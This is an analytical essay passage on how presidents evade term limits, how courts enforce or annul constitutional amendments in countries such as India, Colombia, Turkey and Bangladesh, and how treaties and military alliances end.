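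In one sense the Congolese limit held, because Kabila never got a third term. Delaying an election usually keeps a president in office for only a couple more years, since he eventually runs out of excuses. José Eduardo dos Santos of Angola is the exception. His term was due to end in 2002, the year a long civil war finished, and he put off the election until 2012. Kabila's successor, Félix Tshisekedi, has considered a different route. In 2024, during his second term, he announced plans for a new constitution.

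Presidents used to disregard term limits more openly. *On the Evasion of Executive Term Limits* (Ginsburg, Melton and Elkins, 2011) counted nine leaders who simply ignored them, from Costa Rica in 1870 to Eritrea in 1993. Versteeg and colleagues found none after 2000. They argue that modern autocrats usually come to power through elections and want to look lawful, and that a breach of a term limit is too obvious to deny. China's government violates the constitution's guarantee of free speech without amending it, but it amended the constitution in 2018 so that Xi Jinping could have a third term.

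The last route is force, which needs no legal argument. After a coup in 2010, Niger's new constitution restored the two-term limit and made it unamendable again. The next president, Mahamadou Issoufou, served his two terms and left in 2021. In 2023 soldiers overthrew his successor and suspended the constitution, which ended the clause's protection. Guinea's president Alpha Condé won a third term under his replacement constitution in 2020, and the army removed him in 2021. Coups were rarer in the 2010s than in the 1960s, but West Africa has had several since 2020.

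### Sixty attempts to stay

Versteeg and colleagues identified 234 occasions when a president's final term was due to end, and 60 attempts to get around the limit. They sorted the attempts by the main method used.

| Method | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Amending the constitution | 40 | 25 |
| Asking judges to reinterpret the limit | 6 | 5 |
| Installing a successor to control | 6 | 2 |
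| Restarting the count under a new constitution | 5 | 5 |
| Delaying elections | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 60 | 40 |

"The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion" reports that about a third of presidents who reached the end of their last term tried to stay, or about half excluding the strongest democracies. Its count of 60 out of 234 is closer to a quarter, so the one-third figure presumably excludes presidents who lost office early. By either figure, most presidents left when they were supposed to.

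"Success" here means getting past the term limit, which does not always mean staying in power. Abdoulaye Wade of Senegal counts as a success because the constitutional court let him stand for a third term in 2012. He then lost the election, partly because voters resented the manoeuvre. In six of the 60 cases, the person who stood to gain was a former or future president.

All sixteen presidents who proposed abolishing the term limit succeeded, while eleven of the fifteen who asked for one extra term failed. Versteeg and colleagues think that only very strong presidents ask for abolition. They are probably right, but the perfect record slightly overstates how often abolition succeeds. Bakili Muluzi of Malawi first proposed abolition in 2002 and fell three votes short of the required majority. He then asked for a single extra term, and that bill never left committee.

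Twelve of the fifteen failed amendments failed because of resistance that the president had not expected. Protesters set fire to parliament in Burkina Faso in 2014 and in Paraguay in 2017, and both presidents gave up their amendments. In Zambia and Nigeria the president's own party turned against him. Colombia was the only country where a court defeated the amendment. It did so in 2010, and President Álvaro Uribe stepped down even though some polls put his approval at about 90 per cent.

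These failures are good evidence for Weingast's theory that a clear rule helps people resist together. A proposal to change a term limit is public, easy to understand and tied to one man's ambition. It can unite opposition parties, students, churches and business owners who agree about little else. Autocrats are also bad at predicting such resistance, because people who fear the government do not tell pollsters what they think. But resistance can fail. Paul Biya of Cameroon abolished his term limit in 2008 after riots in which dozens of people died.

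Courts did much less to stop presidents, and they helped in some way in 30 per cent of the successful evasions. Few courts have halted an attempt. Versteeg and colleagues say only Colombia's constitutional court has ever done so, but their own account of Guatemala contradicts this, since judges there kept Torres off the ballot. The Caribbean Court of Justice, Guyana's final court of appeal, also restored a term limit in 2018 after a lower court had struck it down.

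### Do unamendable limits hold better?

Versteeg and colleagues do not compare unamendable term limits with ordinary ones. The political scientist Zachary Elkins addresses this question in *How to Enforce Term Limits?*, a workshop paper that compares "hard" limits with other devices, such as rewards for presidents who leave on time. One such reward is Africa's Ibrahim Prize, which goes to leaders who governed well and respected their term limits. Issoufou of Niger won it in March 2021, a few weeks before he stepped down.

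In seven of the countries discussed above, a president got past an unamendable term limit, at least for a time: Niger in 2009, Honduras and Congo-Brazzaville in 2015, the Democratic Republic of Congo in 2016, Guinea in 2020, El Salvador in 2021 and the Central African Republic in 2023. Unamendable limits held in Guatemala in 2012, Niger in 2021 and Mauritania in 2019, where President Mohamed Ould Abdel Aziz left office although members of his party had petitioned for a change. The seven evasions show that making a limit unamendable does not stop a determined president. These counts cannot be used to calculate a failure rate, however, because evasions are more likely to make news than punctual departures.

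None of the seven evasions began with a double amendment. Perhaps openly deleting the ban looked worse than winning over a court or writing a new constitution. If so, an unamendable clause does push presidents toward other methods.

A clause that drives a president from parliament to a court he controls could make his task easier. In the figures above, amendment succeeded in 25 of 40 cases, while reinterpretation, a restarted count and delay together succeeded in 13 of 14. Presidents choose the method that suits them, so the second group probably includes many who already had a friendly court or a new constitution. A president with neither might do no better than those who tried amendment. Still, the amendments that failed did so mostly because the public could see them coming, and a court ruling gives people much less warning.

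A government can also replace the constitution, but a referendum on a new constitution is at least as visible as an amendment. The clause makes the change harder, since the president has to reopen the whole constitution to change one article. Tandja lost power after doing this, while Sassou Nguesso and Touadéra stayed in office.

A term limit that survives one attempt to remove it may face another, and a president has to win only once. Hugo Chávez of Venezuela lost a referendum on abolishing term limits in 2007 but won a second in 2009. *Time to go* (Cassani and Tomini, 2023), a study of African term limits that survived, separates compliance from enforcement, since a president who leaves willingly has not tested the limit.

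Some lawyers would make term limits less strict. Dixon and Landau (2020) argue in *Constitutional End Games* that would-be autocrats are more likely to obey a limit that forces them out for only one term, because they can hope to return, and that other politicians can build support in the meantime. By this argument, the American rule, which bars a president for life after two terms, is a poor model for fragile democracies. Russia is a counterexample. Putin obeyed such a limit in 2008 but lost very little power during his four years out of the presidency, and in 2020 he had the constitution amended so that his earlier terms no longer counted.

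## What happens when courts enforce unamendable clauses?

Germany's Constitutional Court has never annulled an amendment, and few courts have blocked presidents who wanted to stay in office. But some courts have annulled amendments that received all the votes the constitution required, relying on either a written unamendable clause or unwritten principles.

### How a challenge works

Countries differ in who may challenge an amendment. In France, the president of the Senate brought a case in 1962 and sixty senators brought another in 2003. In Peru, a local bar association sued in 2020. Bangladesh lets any citizen sue over a public wrong, because its judges have held that a "person aggrieved" can be someone "whose heart bleeds for his less fortunate fellow beings". In Ukraine and Moldova, the constitutional court reviews amendments before they are adopted.

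Judges rarely cause controversy by checking whether parliament followed the constitution's procedure for passing an amendment. If Greek legislators amended their constitution again after three years, a court could find a breach of the required five-year wait by checking the dates. Deciding whether an amendment's content conflicts with a protected principle takes much more judgment. Albert, Nakashidze and Olcay (2019), in *The Formalist Resistance to Unconstitutional Constitutional Amendments*, consider this second kind of review harder to justify when the unamendable clause is broadly worded, and hardest when the constitution contains no such clause at all.

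When a court annuls an amendment, it usually treats the old wording as restored. The outcome can depend on how many judges must agree. In Peru, five of the seven constitutional judges held in 2021 that they could review even an amendment approved by referendum, according to Abebe's *The Constitutional Regulation of the Power of Courts to Review Constitutional Amendments*. Only two of the five thought that the amendment before them, on the periodic evaluation of judges, violated a protected principle. Annulment required five votes, so the amendment stood.

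### Limits that nobody wrote down

India's constitution has no unamendable clause, and in 1951 its Supreme Court held that parliament could amend any part of it. In 1967, after years of conflict over land reform and property rights, the court reversed itself and ruled that parliament could not use amendments to take away fundamental rights. The ruling applied only to future amendments.

Kesavananda Bharati, the head of a Hindu monastery in Kerala, then challenged limits on the monastery's land. In 1973, seven of the thirteen judges who heard the case announced what lawyers call the basic structure doctrine. Under it, Parliament may amend any article, including those on fundamental rights, but may not destroy the constitution's basic structure. The argument rests on the meaning of "amend", because an amended constitution must still be recognizably the same one.

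No article lists what belongs to the basic structure. The judges inferred it from the constitution's stated values and from how its parts fit together. Their examples included the supremacy of the constitution, republican and democratic government, secularism, the separation of powers and federalism.

In 1976, during Indira Gandhi's state of emergency, parliament added a provision barring courts from questioning constitutional amendments. The Supreme Court struck it down in 1980, so the doctrine now protects the court's own power to apply it.

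Tommasini (2024) estimates in *Judicial self-empowerment and unconstitutional constitutional amendments* that about two thirds of the courts that can review amendments gave themselves the power, and that many of the rest have stretched what their constitutions allow. It is puzzling that politicians tolerate this, since judges control neither money nor soldiers. Tommasini studied Colombia, India and Malaysia and argues that judges chose to claim the power when politicians were too divided to retaliate, in minor cases that nobody would fight over, or in rulings that gave the government the result it wanted.

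In 1973, India's Supreme Court upheld most of the land reform amendments but announced that it could have annulled them. Governments find it hard to attack a court that has just ruled in their favour, and when the court later uses this power against them, it can cite the earlier ruling as precedent.

### Twenty-eight annulments in Europe

Hein's *Constitutional Entrenchment Clauses as Measures of Militant Democracy* analyses 114 decisions by European supreme and constitutional courts between 1945 and 2016. In 28 of them, about a quarter, judges annulled an amendment citing an entrenchment clause, Hein's term for both prohibitions and constraints. Most of these annulments came after 1990 in Central and Eastern Europe, in which Hein includes Turkey.

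Hein then assessed whether each annulment was "functional", meaning that it helped protect essentials such as democracy, human rights or the rule of law. Only about a third (roughly nine rulings) met this test. In his view, most of the others restricted democratic self-government without justification. He concludes that entrenchment clauses are not an effective way for democracies to defend themselves.

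A second conference paper by Hein, *Constitutional Review of Constitutional Amendments*, counts 153 decisions over the same period. The larger total probably includes cases in which no entrenchment clause was at issue. Here too, courts usually left amendments alone, but most of the annulments were "democracy-adverse". Of the seven possible explanations Hein tested, three mattered most: the country's level of democracy, the politicization of judicial appointments and the fragmentation of the party system. The clauses acted as a catalyst by giving claimants a chance to challenge amendments and judges a chance to annul them. Hein published the research in the International Journal of Constitutional Law (2020), and the final totals may differ from these.

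The finding that a third of annulments were functional depends heavily on what Hein considers essential to a constitution. Other scholars can partly check his judgments, because his data page, *Forschungsdaten*, lists replication data for a related book chapter. Counting rulings is a bigger problem, because it gives each one the same weight. Nine rulings that stopped serious attacks on democracy might be worth nineteen bad ones if the bad ones did little harm. The count also omits amendments that politicians never proposed because they expected to lose in court.

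### What four rulings changed

Colombia's 2010 ruling had the clearest benefit, although Colombia has no unamendable clause to enforce. Its constitution also limits the Constitutional Court to checking whether legislators followed the right procedure. The judges avoided this limit by arguing that the power to amend the constitution does not include the power to replace it. They reasoned that legislators who replace the constitution under the name of an amendment act without authority, which is a procedural fault.

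Colombia's Constitutional Court used this test in 2005 and allowed President Álvaro Uribe to run for a second term. In 2010 it blocked a referendum on a third. The judges found that twelve years in office would give one president too much influence over the bodies meant to check him. They also found irregularities in how supporters had financed the referendum campaign. The line between eight years and twelve is debatable, but Uribe obeyed the ruling, and it stopped a popular president from extending his own power.

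The Czech ruling of 2009 did much less for democracy. After the government lost a confidence vote, the parties agreed to an early election and passed a one-off constitutional act to shorten the term of the lower house. One deputy, Miloš Melčák, complained that this violated his right to serve a full term. A month before the planned election, the Constitutional Court annulled the act under a clause of the Czech constitution that forbids changes to "the essential requirements for a democratic state governed by the rule of law".

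According to Albert and colleagues, the Czech judges reasoned that if politicians may not lengthen their terms, they may not shorten them either, since both violate the principle of regular terms. This argument is weak because politicians who shorten their term face the voters sooner instead of avoiding them. The judges' objection to a special exception for a single election was better. Parliament responded within days by adding a general procedure that let the lower house dissolve itself. The Social Democrats then decided not to use it, and the election took place on the normal date in May 2010.

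Turkey's constitution makes secularism unamendable, but its drafters tried to keep judges from enforcing this. Since 1982 the Constitutional Court has been allowed to check only whether enough members proposed an amendment, whether enough voted for it and whether parliament debated it twice. The drafters were this specific because the court had got around a looser limit in the 1970s, when it was supposed to review only procedure. It had argued that the constitution forbade even proposing certain amendments, so whether a proposal was allowed was a question of procedure.

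In February 2008 about three quarters of Turkey's parliament voted for an amendment meant to let women wear headscarves at universities. It guaranteed equal treatment in public services and access to higher education, without mentioning headscarves. In June the Constitutional Court annulled the amendment for violating secularism, reviving its argument from the 1970s that there could be no valid majority for a proposal nobody was allowed to make.

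The Turkish judges took a power that the constitution had expressly denied them and used it to preserve the ban on students wearing headscarves in universities. The ruling had little lasting effect, because from 2010 the state's higher education board told universities to stop enforcing the ban, and it faded without any amendment.

The Slovak ruling of 30 January 2019 protected judges themselves by annulling a constitutional amendment that required judges and judicial candidates to pass a security check by a government agency. Slovakia has no unamendable clause, but the Constitutional Court found an "implicit substantive core" in the constitution that includes judicial independence. Garlicki and Roznai note that no European court had previously annulled an amendment on the basis of implied limits. In December 2020, parliament amended the constitution to bar the court from ruling on whether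 amendments are constitutional.

### The court that annulled an eternity clause

Judges in Bangladesh used a doctrine of unwritten limits on constitutional amendment to annul a written limit, Article 7B. The Fifteenth Amendment added this article in 2011, under Prime Minister Sheikh Hasina. The article made the preamble, most of the first three parts of the constitution and every provision on its "basic structures" unamendable. It was in the first part and also protected itself, so on paper legislators could not repeal it first and then amend the provisions it covered.

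The Fifteenth Amendment also added Article 7A, which made it sedition to repeal any part of the constitution by unconstitutional means or to undermine citizens' confidence in it. The offence carried the heaviest penalty available under existing law.

The same amendment abolished the caretaker system, under which a non-party government took over before each election to keep the vote fair. Hasina's government then ran three national elections, two of which the main opposition party boycotted. In August 2024 a mass uprising drove her from power.

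Within months, a group of citizens led by the campaigner Badiul Alam Majumdar challenged the amendment. Two judges ruled on 17 December 2024. The High Court Division's *Dr. Badiul Alam Majumdar & ors Vs. Government of Bangladesh & ors* (2025) gives their main findings:

- Article 7B was void because it contradicted the supremacy of the people's will and took away later parliaments' power to amend.
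- Article 7A was void because it was too vague to tell people what the offence was, and because it restricted free thought and speech.
- Abolishing the caretaker system had damaged democracy, which is part of the basic structure.
- Parliament had removed the requirement of a referendum for certain amendments without holding a referendum on the removal. The judges restored the requirement as it stood in 1991.
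- Parliament could not let other courts exercise the High Court's power to enforce fundamental rights.

The judges left the rest of the Fifteenth Amendment to the next parliament. They also found that the bill lacked the long title the constitution requires, listing every article to be changed. They could have annulled the whole amendment for that reason alone, but chose not to.

Majumdar's group appealed to the Appellate Division, the country's highest court, to have the entire amendment cancelled, according to the Dhaka Tribune. The Islamist party Jamaat-e-Islami also appealed, as did others. On 9 July 2026 the Appellate Division dismissed the appeals and upheld the High Court's ruling. ConstitutionNet's *In Bangladesh, supreme court restores caretaker government system and referendum provision* (2026) reports that the attorney general confirmed that Article 7B was annulled. The eternity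 clause had lasted thirteen years from its adoption to the High Court's ruling.

The judges' objection to Article 7B is understandable, because one party with a large majority in a single parliament had tried to make dozens of articles permanent. On Roznai's theory, a later parliament could have repealed Article 7B even though it barred its own repeal, because it had been created by an amendment.

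The same theory makes the ruling on the caretaker system much harder to defend. An amendment added that system to the 1972 constitution only in 1996, and the High Court held that it had since become part of the basic structure because the main parties and the public supported it. If so, judges can treat one amendment as unamendable because it has broad support and void another for trying to make itself unamendable.

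Judges have also disagreed about the caretaker system itself, even though the constitution's basic structure is supposed to be permanent. In 2011 a majority of the Appellate Division found the system unconstitutional, which gave Hasina's government an argument for abolishing it. *A Moderate Account of Constituent Power* (Mahtab, 2026) describes how the same court set that judgment aside in March 2026 and endorsed the system.

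### Do judges have the authority?

Some courts refuse to review the content of amendments, a position that Albert and colleagues call formalist. Georgia's Constitutional Court takes this position furthest. In 2006 parliament changed the election dates, which, according to one claimant, lengthened its own term by five months and the president's by nine. Between 2010 and 2013 the court rejected three challenges. It reasoned that an amendment becomes part of the constitution once parliament adopts it, and that the constitution cannot be unconstitutional. The court therefore would not consider whether politicians could extend their own terms, unlike the Czech court, which had stopped Czech politicians from shortening theirs.

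France has an unamendable clause, the ban on abolishing the republic, but no court enforces it. In 1962 President Charles de Gaulle wanted voters to elect the president directly. He expected parliament to refuse, so he put the change to a referendum under an article that most lawyers thought did not apply to amendments. About 62 per cent voted yes. The Constitutional Council decided by six votes to four that it could not review a decision made directly by the people. In 2003, when senators argued that a decentralization amendment violated the republican form of government, the council ruled that the constitution gave it no power to review amendments made by parliament either.

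Formalists argue that an amendment passed by the prescribed majority has a better claim to represent the people than a few judges' view of what is essential. A dissenting judge in the Peruvian case objected that what seemed essential to his colleagues "may not seem essential to me".

Roznai answers that amenders are only the people's agents, so a court that annuls an amendment exceeding the agents' mandate is protecting the people's original decision against their representatives. This is a good reply to the Georgian judges, who assume the point in dispute, that amendments and the constitution have equal rank. Albert and colleagues point out that the judges' reasoning could even protect an amendment passed with too few votes if nobody challenged it before it took effect.

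However, the theory assumes that the original constitution has more popular authority than later amendments, which is not always true. Albert and colleagues note that the US Constitution needed the approval of nine of the thirteen states to take effect, whereas an amendment would have needed ten. It is also hard to say that an agent has disobeyed voters when they approved the amendment themselves, as they can in France.

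The other gap is that judges are also agents. Even if the amending power has limits, courts should not necessarily have the final say on what they are. An explicit clause helps because its drafters at least identified something that amenders must not change. A court that infers limits from the constitution's general character has to define the amenders' instructions as well as enforce them.

Courts can sometimes stop an amendment without finding that any part of the constitution is unamendable. In 2022 Kenya's Supreme Court considered a package of amendments promoted by President Uhuru Kenyatta. Two lower courts had held that the constitution had a basic structure, which Kenyans could change only through public education, consultation, a constituent assembly and a referendum. The Supreme Court rejected this, finding that the written amendment procedure gave enough protection. It still blocked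 the package, because Kenyatta had started it as a popular initiative, a route meant for citizens, not the president.

### Who has the last word?

A standard defence of judicial review is that politicians can respond to a ruling against an ordinary law by amending the constitution. Garlicki and Roznai observe that this defence no longer works once judges can annul amendments too. If a court misreads an unamendable clause, nobody can correct the error by lawful amendment. The people can still adopt a new constitution, or the judges can change their minds.

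An unamendable clause therefore transfers power from those who could have amended the constitution to the judges who interpret it. The broader the wording, the more power judges gain. A court enforcing a ban on monarchy has little to decide, but a court enforcing "secularism" can decide what students may wear, and a court enforcing "the essential requirements for a democratic state" can decide when an election takes place.

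Judges have often used this power to protect courts, as in the Indian ruling of 1980, the Slovak ruling of 2019 and part of the Bangladeshi ruling. They may have been acting out of self-interest, or they may have been defending the constitution, since a government that wants to escape constitutional limits has good reason to attack the courts first. It is hard to tell which from the judgments alone, because a self-interested court and a conscientious one would both write about judicial independence.

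Abebe proposes that constitutions openly give courts the power to review amendments and regulate how they use it. Drafters could then specify what judges may review and how many must agree. Peru requires five of seven votes, but an ordinary statute sets that number, so legislators could raise it to protect their own amendments. Abebe would also require support from more than one party for some amendments, which would leave less for judges to decide. Turkey's experience suggests that written limits on judges are open to interpretation.

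Politicians who cannot change a clause or limit the court can still try to change the judges. In 2010 Turkey's Constitutional Court annulled parts of an amendment on how to select judges but left most of it intact. Voters approved the rest that September, enlarging the court from eleven regular members to seventeen.

In 2016 Turkey's parliament passed an amendment that temporarily lifted the immunity of members facing prosecution, and seventy members challenged it. The enlarged court unanimously held that it could check only the three points of procedure listed in the constitution, although the unamendable articles had the same wording as in 2008. Later that year police arrested the leaders of the main Kurdish party. Ergun Özbudun, a Turkish constitutional scholar cited by Garlicki and Roznai, attributes the court's new restraint partly to the governing party's almost total control of the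 judiciary.

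## How do modern treaties with no end date come to an end?

A constitution usually has a court that can rule on a breach, even if politicians later fill it with their allies, but treaties seldom have anything comparable. An international court can hear a dispute only if the governments involved have accepted its jurisdiction, and it has no police to enforce its ruling. Governments still mostly stay in treaties even when leaving would suit them, and those that leave have often written a lawful way out beforehand.

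### When the text is silent

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, adopted in 1969, sets the rules for ending treaties. Article 54 allows a treaty to end, or a party to leave, as the treaty's text provides, or at any time if all the parties agree. Even a perpetual treaty therefore has no real equivalent of an unamendable clause, because its parties can always lawfully release one another from it.

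Article 56 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties covers treaties with no provision on ending or leaving. A party may not withdraw from one unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to do so. A party with that right must give at least twelve months' notice.

Helfer's *Terminating Treaties* (2012) describes the dispute behind this wording. Two British lawyers prepared drafts for the UN's International Law Commission. In 1957 Gerald Fitzmaurice proposed a presumption that nobody could leave a treaty that did not mention withdrawal, with exceptions for alliances and commercial treaties, among others. In 1963 Humphrey Waldock proposed sorting treaties by type, so that governments could leave alliances, trade agreements and international organizations, while treaties on boundaries, peace, disarmament or the final settlement of a dispute would continue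 indefinitely. The commission could not agree on his lists, so Article 56 refers to a treaty's "nature" without specifying which kinds of treaty a government may leave.

In 1997 North Korea announced its withdrawal from the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which has no exit clause. The UN committee that monitors the covenant replied that the omission was deliberate, since similar treaties of the time had such clauses. It added that the rights belonged to the people living in the country, so a government could not take them away by leaving. The UN Secretary-General also concluded that North Korea could not leave without the consent of every other party, citing Article 54 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, and Denmark refused consent in writing. In 2000 North Korea submitted an overdue report under the covenant, apparently accepting that it was still a member,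 though staying in the treaty did not ensure that it respected the rights.

A treaty can also end after a serious, or "material", breach. If one party to a two-party treaty commits such a breach, the other may end or suspend the treaty. If the treaty has more than two parties, all the other parties must agree to end it or to expel the offender.

Article 62 also lets a government leave a treaty because of a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if the parties did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms what they still have to do. A government cannot use the article to leave a treaty that fixes a boundary, or if its own breach caused the change. Hungary used this argument to defend its 1992 withdrawal from a 1977 treaty with Czechoslovakia on building dams on the Danube. It pointed to the end of communism,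 the project's worsening economics and new environmental knowledge. The International Court of Justice rejected the argument in 1997.

### What governments write instead

Few governments leave the matter to these default rules. In *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses* (2016), the political scientist Barbara Koremenos studied a random sample of 234 agreements from the UN's treaty collection, covering economics, the environment, human rights and security. Of these, 70 per cent let a member withdraw, and 19 per cent have an escape clause, which lets a member set aside an obligation for a while without leaving. Only 13 of the agreements, about 6 per cent, have no withdrawal clause, no escape clause and no limit on their duration, which makes them the closest modern equivalent to the old perpetual treaties.

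Most of the agreements that Koremenos studies in *The Continent of International Law* have an end date, including more than 80 per cent of the economic ones and just over half of the environmental ones. In an earlier sample of 146 treaties, which Helfer cites, two thirds had a fixed term, but only 44 per cent of the human rights treaties did.

Most exit clauses require six or twelve months' notice, and some bar withdrawal during the treaty's first years. Under the Geneva Conventions on the conduct of war, a government that gives notice during a conflict remains bound until peace returns. Many investment treaties continue to protect existing investments for ten to twenty years after a government leaves. Hardly any treaties outside arms control require a reason for leaving, and in arms control the departing government judges for itself whether its reason is good enough.

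These delays prevent a government from leaving a treaty one day and doing what it forbids the next. Leaving also does not cancel liability for earlier breaches. Trinidad and Tobago gave notice in 1998 that it was leaving the American Convention on Human Rights, after rulings that made executions there almost impossible. The regional human rights commission continued to hear complaints about what the country had done as a member.

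### How often governments leave

In *Exiting Treaties*, Helfer (2005) counted 1,547 withdrawals from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004, against 32,021 ratifications. From 1975 onward, a government left such a treaty about once every ten days. But only 191 of the 5,416 treaties concluded after 1945, or 3.5 per cent, had any withdrawals. The share was higher, at 14 per cent, for treaties concluded from 1945 to 1949.

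In ten of the twelve five-year periods that Helfer examined, withdrawals came to between 0.5 and 1.3 per cent of all ratifications registered since 1945. A country's chance of leaving a given treaty was therefore roughly 0.1 to 0.3 per cent a year, whereas constitutions end at a rate of 3 or 4 per cent a year. This comparison makes treaty commitments look more durable than they are, because the count omits governments that ignore a treaty without leaving it, and because many treaties require little of their members. Helfer also left out two-party treaties, which account for many more exits, and treaties without an exit clause.

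Some withdrawals are a form of bargaining. The United States left the International Labour Organization in the 1970s and UNESCO in the 1980s, stopped funding them, and rejoined after they had changed. In the 1990s, the United States and the European Communities left the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade and joined the new World Trade Organization. Developing countries then had to accept the new terms or lose their trading rights with both. Other withdrawals are routine, as when a government joins a revised version of a treaty and leaves the old one.

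### How alliances end

Military alliances are a harder test than most treaties because keeping one may mean going to war. *Premature Alliance Termination* (Leeds and Savun, 2006) traced 304 bilateral alliances formed from 1816 to 1989, excluding pacts that promised only non-aggression.

| How the alliance ended | Number | Share | Average length in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A member violated it or abandoned it early | 105 | 34% | 8.8 |
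| The members renegotiated their main obligations | 75 | 25% | 14.3 |
| It had served its purpose or reached its end date | 47 | 16% | 7.9 |
| A member lost its independence, usually by conquest | 33 | 11% | 11.2 |
| Still in force in 2001, or replaced on the same main terms | 44 | 15% | – |

Excluding the last row, violation accounts for 40 per cent of endings. The alliances that ended lasted about 10.6 years on average, based on the table, although the paper gives 9.3. Those that ended in violation lasted slightly longer than those that were fulfilled, so an alliance's long life is poor evidence that its members kept their word.

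Leeds and Savun then estimated what raises or lowers the risk of each kind of ending in a given year. The results largely matched their expectation that alliances break down when the conditions that produced them change. The risk of an early end, by violation or renegotiation, rose by 88 per cent once either member's share of world power had shifted by more than a tenth, by 53 per cent after a significant change in either member's political institutions, and by 62 per cent after a large fall in outside threats, though the last estimate depends on what counts as a large fall. The risk more than tripled when a member formed a new alliance with an outsider, but Leeds and Savun caution that this is partly because governments that already wanted to leave went looking for a new partner.

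Violation was less than half as likely when both members were democracies, when a great power had allied with a minor one, or when the treaty also covered matters such as trade. Joint military planning in peacetime, which Leeds and Savun had expected to hold allies together, was associated with about twice the risk of violation. Formal ratification made no detectable difference to violation. It seemed to make renegotiation rarer, which would mean that making a promise more solemn mainly makes it harder to adjust, but the evidence on renegotiation is fairly weak.

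### Do allies fight when it matters?

*Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (Leeds, 2003) found that states honoured their alliance commitments in about 75 per cent of cases between 1816 and 1944. Great powers and non-democracies broke theirs more often, as did states whose power or institutions had changed since they made the promise. *Reassessing the fulfillment of alliance commitments in war* (Berkemeier and Fuhrmann, 2018) extended the period to 2003, and the rate fell to 50 per cent because compliance was much worse after 1945. The newest estimate, from *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?* (Chiba, Johnson and Leeds, 2025), is about two thirds over two centuries. That paper also finds a decline after 1945, but attributes the low figure for multilateral alliances to a few closely related cases.

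Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a promise. Storm (2023), in *Measuring alliance reliability*, points out that the earliest studies, which found that allies joined their partners' wars only about a quarter of the time, had included pacts that promised only neutrality or consultation. Defence pacts can also limit what they promise. The United States had limited its obligations under the Southeast Asia Treaty Organization to communist aggression, so it broke no promise under that treaty by staying out of the 1971 war between India and Pakistan.

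A more serious problem with all these rates is that they cover only alliances that were tested by war. An alliance that deters every attacker is never counted. In Berkemeier and Fuhrmann's data, the United States has not honoured any alliance commitment in war since 1945, yet most of its alliances have lasted and many governments rely on them for their security. Half or two thirds is therefore a reasonable estimate of how often states honour their commitments once deterrence has failed, but it probably understates the value of an alliance.

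Researchers also disagree about whether democracies are more reliable allies. An article for IGCC, a University of California institute that studies conflict, attributes a state's reliability to its strategic situation and its opportunities to renege, rather than to its domestic institutions. Democracies may have looked like better allies partly because they had less temptation to renege.

### Four permanent arrangements that ended

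| Commitment | Period | Claim to permanence | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black Sea clauses | 1856–1871 | Warships barred "in perpetuity" | Russia repudiated them and the other powers then consented |
| US rights in the Panama Canal Zone | 1903–1999 | Granted "in perpetuity" | Panama and the United States negotiated new treaties |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty | 1972–2002 | "Unlimited duration" | The United States gave notice |
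| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | 1987–2019 | "Unlimited duration" | The United States alleged a breach and gave notice |

After Russia lost the Crimean War, the 1856 Treaty of Paris barred it from keeping a war fleet or naval arsenals on the Black Sea. The ban also applied to the Ottoman Empire, but the Ottomans could keep a fleet elsewhere and bring it in. In October 1870, while France was losing a war with Prussia, the Russian foreign minister, Alexander Gorchakov, announced that Russia no longer considered itself bound by the ban. He argued that others had already broken the treaty and that naval warfare had changed. France could not respond, Prussia wanted Russia to stay neutral, and Britain did not want to fight alone.

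The powers met in London and declared in January 1871 that no state can release itself from a treaty without the consent of the other parties. In March they consented to Russia's release. The declaration still preserved the rule that Article 54 now states, and Russia thought it worth signing although it already had what it wanted.

The United States obtained its rights in Panama by treaty in November 1903, two weeks after helping the country break away from Colombia. Panama's envoy, the French engineer Philippe Bunau-Varilla, signed away the "use, occupation and control" of a strip of land across the country before the Panamanian delegation could reach Washington. Panamanians resented the treaty from the start, and riots in 1964 killed more than twenty people. By the 1970s American officials feared they could not protect the canal from sabotage in a hostile country.

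US President Jimmy Carter and Panama's military ruler, Omar Torrijos, signed two new treaties in 1977. The US Senate approved each with one vote to spare. The Canal Zone ceased to exist in 1979, and Panama took over the canal on the last day of 1999. The United States, the stronger party, had agreed to give up a perpetual right, which is surprising given the older record. It did so after deciding that the right had become a liability. One of the replacement treaties declares the canal permanently neutral and has no end date.

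The ABM Treaty limited American and Soviet defences against nuclear missiles, so that neither side could hope to survive a war it had started. Either side could withdraw on six months' notice if it decided that "extraordinary events" had jeopardized its "supreme interests". President George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001, citing the danger of missiles from other states and of terrorists with weapons of mass destruction. The treaty ended the following June. Russia called the withdrawal a mistake but did not claim it was unlawful.

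The INF Treaty had a similar withdrawal clause. It banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and by 1991 the two sides had destroyed 2,692 of them. From 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a forbidden missile. Russia denied this and made accusations of its own. In February 2019 the United States suspended its obligations because of the alleged breach and gave six months' notice of withdrawal. It could have tried to end the treaty for breach alone, but Russia disputed the breach, and the withdrawal clause let the country leaving decide whether its reasons were sufficient.

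Both arms treaties lasted about thirty years. Each was a bargain between two superpowers, and each ended after the Soviet Union collapsed and American officials began to worry about other countries' missiles, including China's in the case of the INF Treaty. Leeds and Savun found the same pattern in alliances.

### Two that lasted

England and Portugal formed an alliance in 1373 and swore perpetual friendship at Windsor in 1386. Both governments still regard the alliance as in force, despite periods of hostility between the two countries. From 1580 to 1640 the kings of Spain also ruled Portugal, and the Spanish Armada sailed against England from Lisbon in 1588. In 1890 Britain threatened Portugal to make it withdraw from territory in southern Africa, and in 1898 it secretly discussed with Germany how to divide Portugal's colonies between them.

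The alliance did sometimes bring help. Portugal entered the First World War in 1916 after seizing German ships at Britain's request. It stayed neutral in the Second, with British approval, though in 1943 Winston Churchill invoked the treaty of 1373 to obtain bases in the Azores. But when India invaded the Portuguese colony of Goa in 1961, Britain declined to fight a fellow member of the Commonwealth. Since 1949 both countries have relied mainly on NATO for their defence.

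Leeds and Savun count an alliance as continuing for as long as its members affirm that it does, even if they seem to have violated it. For example, the English and Portuguese governments have kept the name of their alliance and the habit of renewing it since the fourteenth century, but they have recognized only the obligations they found convenient.

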